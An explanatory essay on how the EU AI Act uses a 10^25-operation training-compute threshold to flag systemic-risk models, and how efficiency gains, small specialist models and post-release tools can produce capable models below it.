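Some laws use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can dispute the classification, and the European Commission can apply it to a model below the threshold.

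TRM shows how little compute a strong narrow result can take. Its ARC-AGI training ran for about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total was at most about 10²¹ operations, or one ten-thousandth of the threshold. TRM is harmless and isn't a general-purpose model, so the rule isn't meant to cover it. But a specialist model for designing something dangerous might also need little compute.

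Catch-up is a more direct problem for the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If a new model needs a tenth of the parameters and the same amount of text, it needs a tenth of the compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, could then match one trained with 10²⁵. In practice the saving is often smaller, because developers train small models on more text.

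Elicitation can also make a model as capable as one above the Act's compute threshold without raising its own compute total. Suppose training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and someone later adds tools that improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. On tasks where the tools help, the model performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The Act counts compute that developers use to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating training data, but better software that a user adds afterwards doesn't change the total.

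Supporters of thresholds reasonably reply that tests have the same weakness. If two settings can make testers miss most of what a model can do, regulators need a warning sign that doesn't depend on the testers' skill. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, well before test results are available. A threshold also spares most small companies and university groups the cost of the extra rules.

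Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. They would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to keep catching models with a given dangerous ability. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 10²³ within two years, which would bring far more developers under the rules. Regulators would have to raise it as models grow if they want to cover only the most capable models of the day, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

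A compute threshold is therefore more useful for choosing which models to test than for exempting models from testing. Regulators could require tests for models above the threshold and still examine smaller models that score unusually well. They could also require new tests when a better harness appears, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose sevenfold without any change to its parameters.
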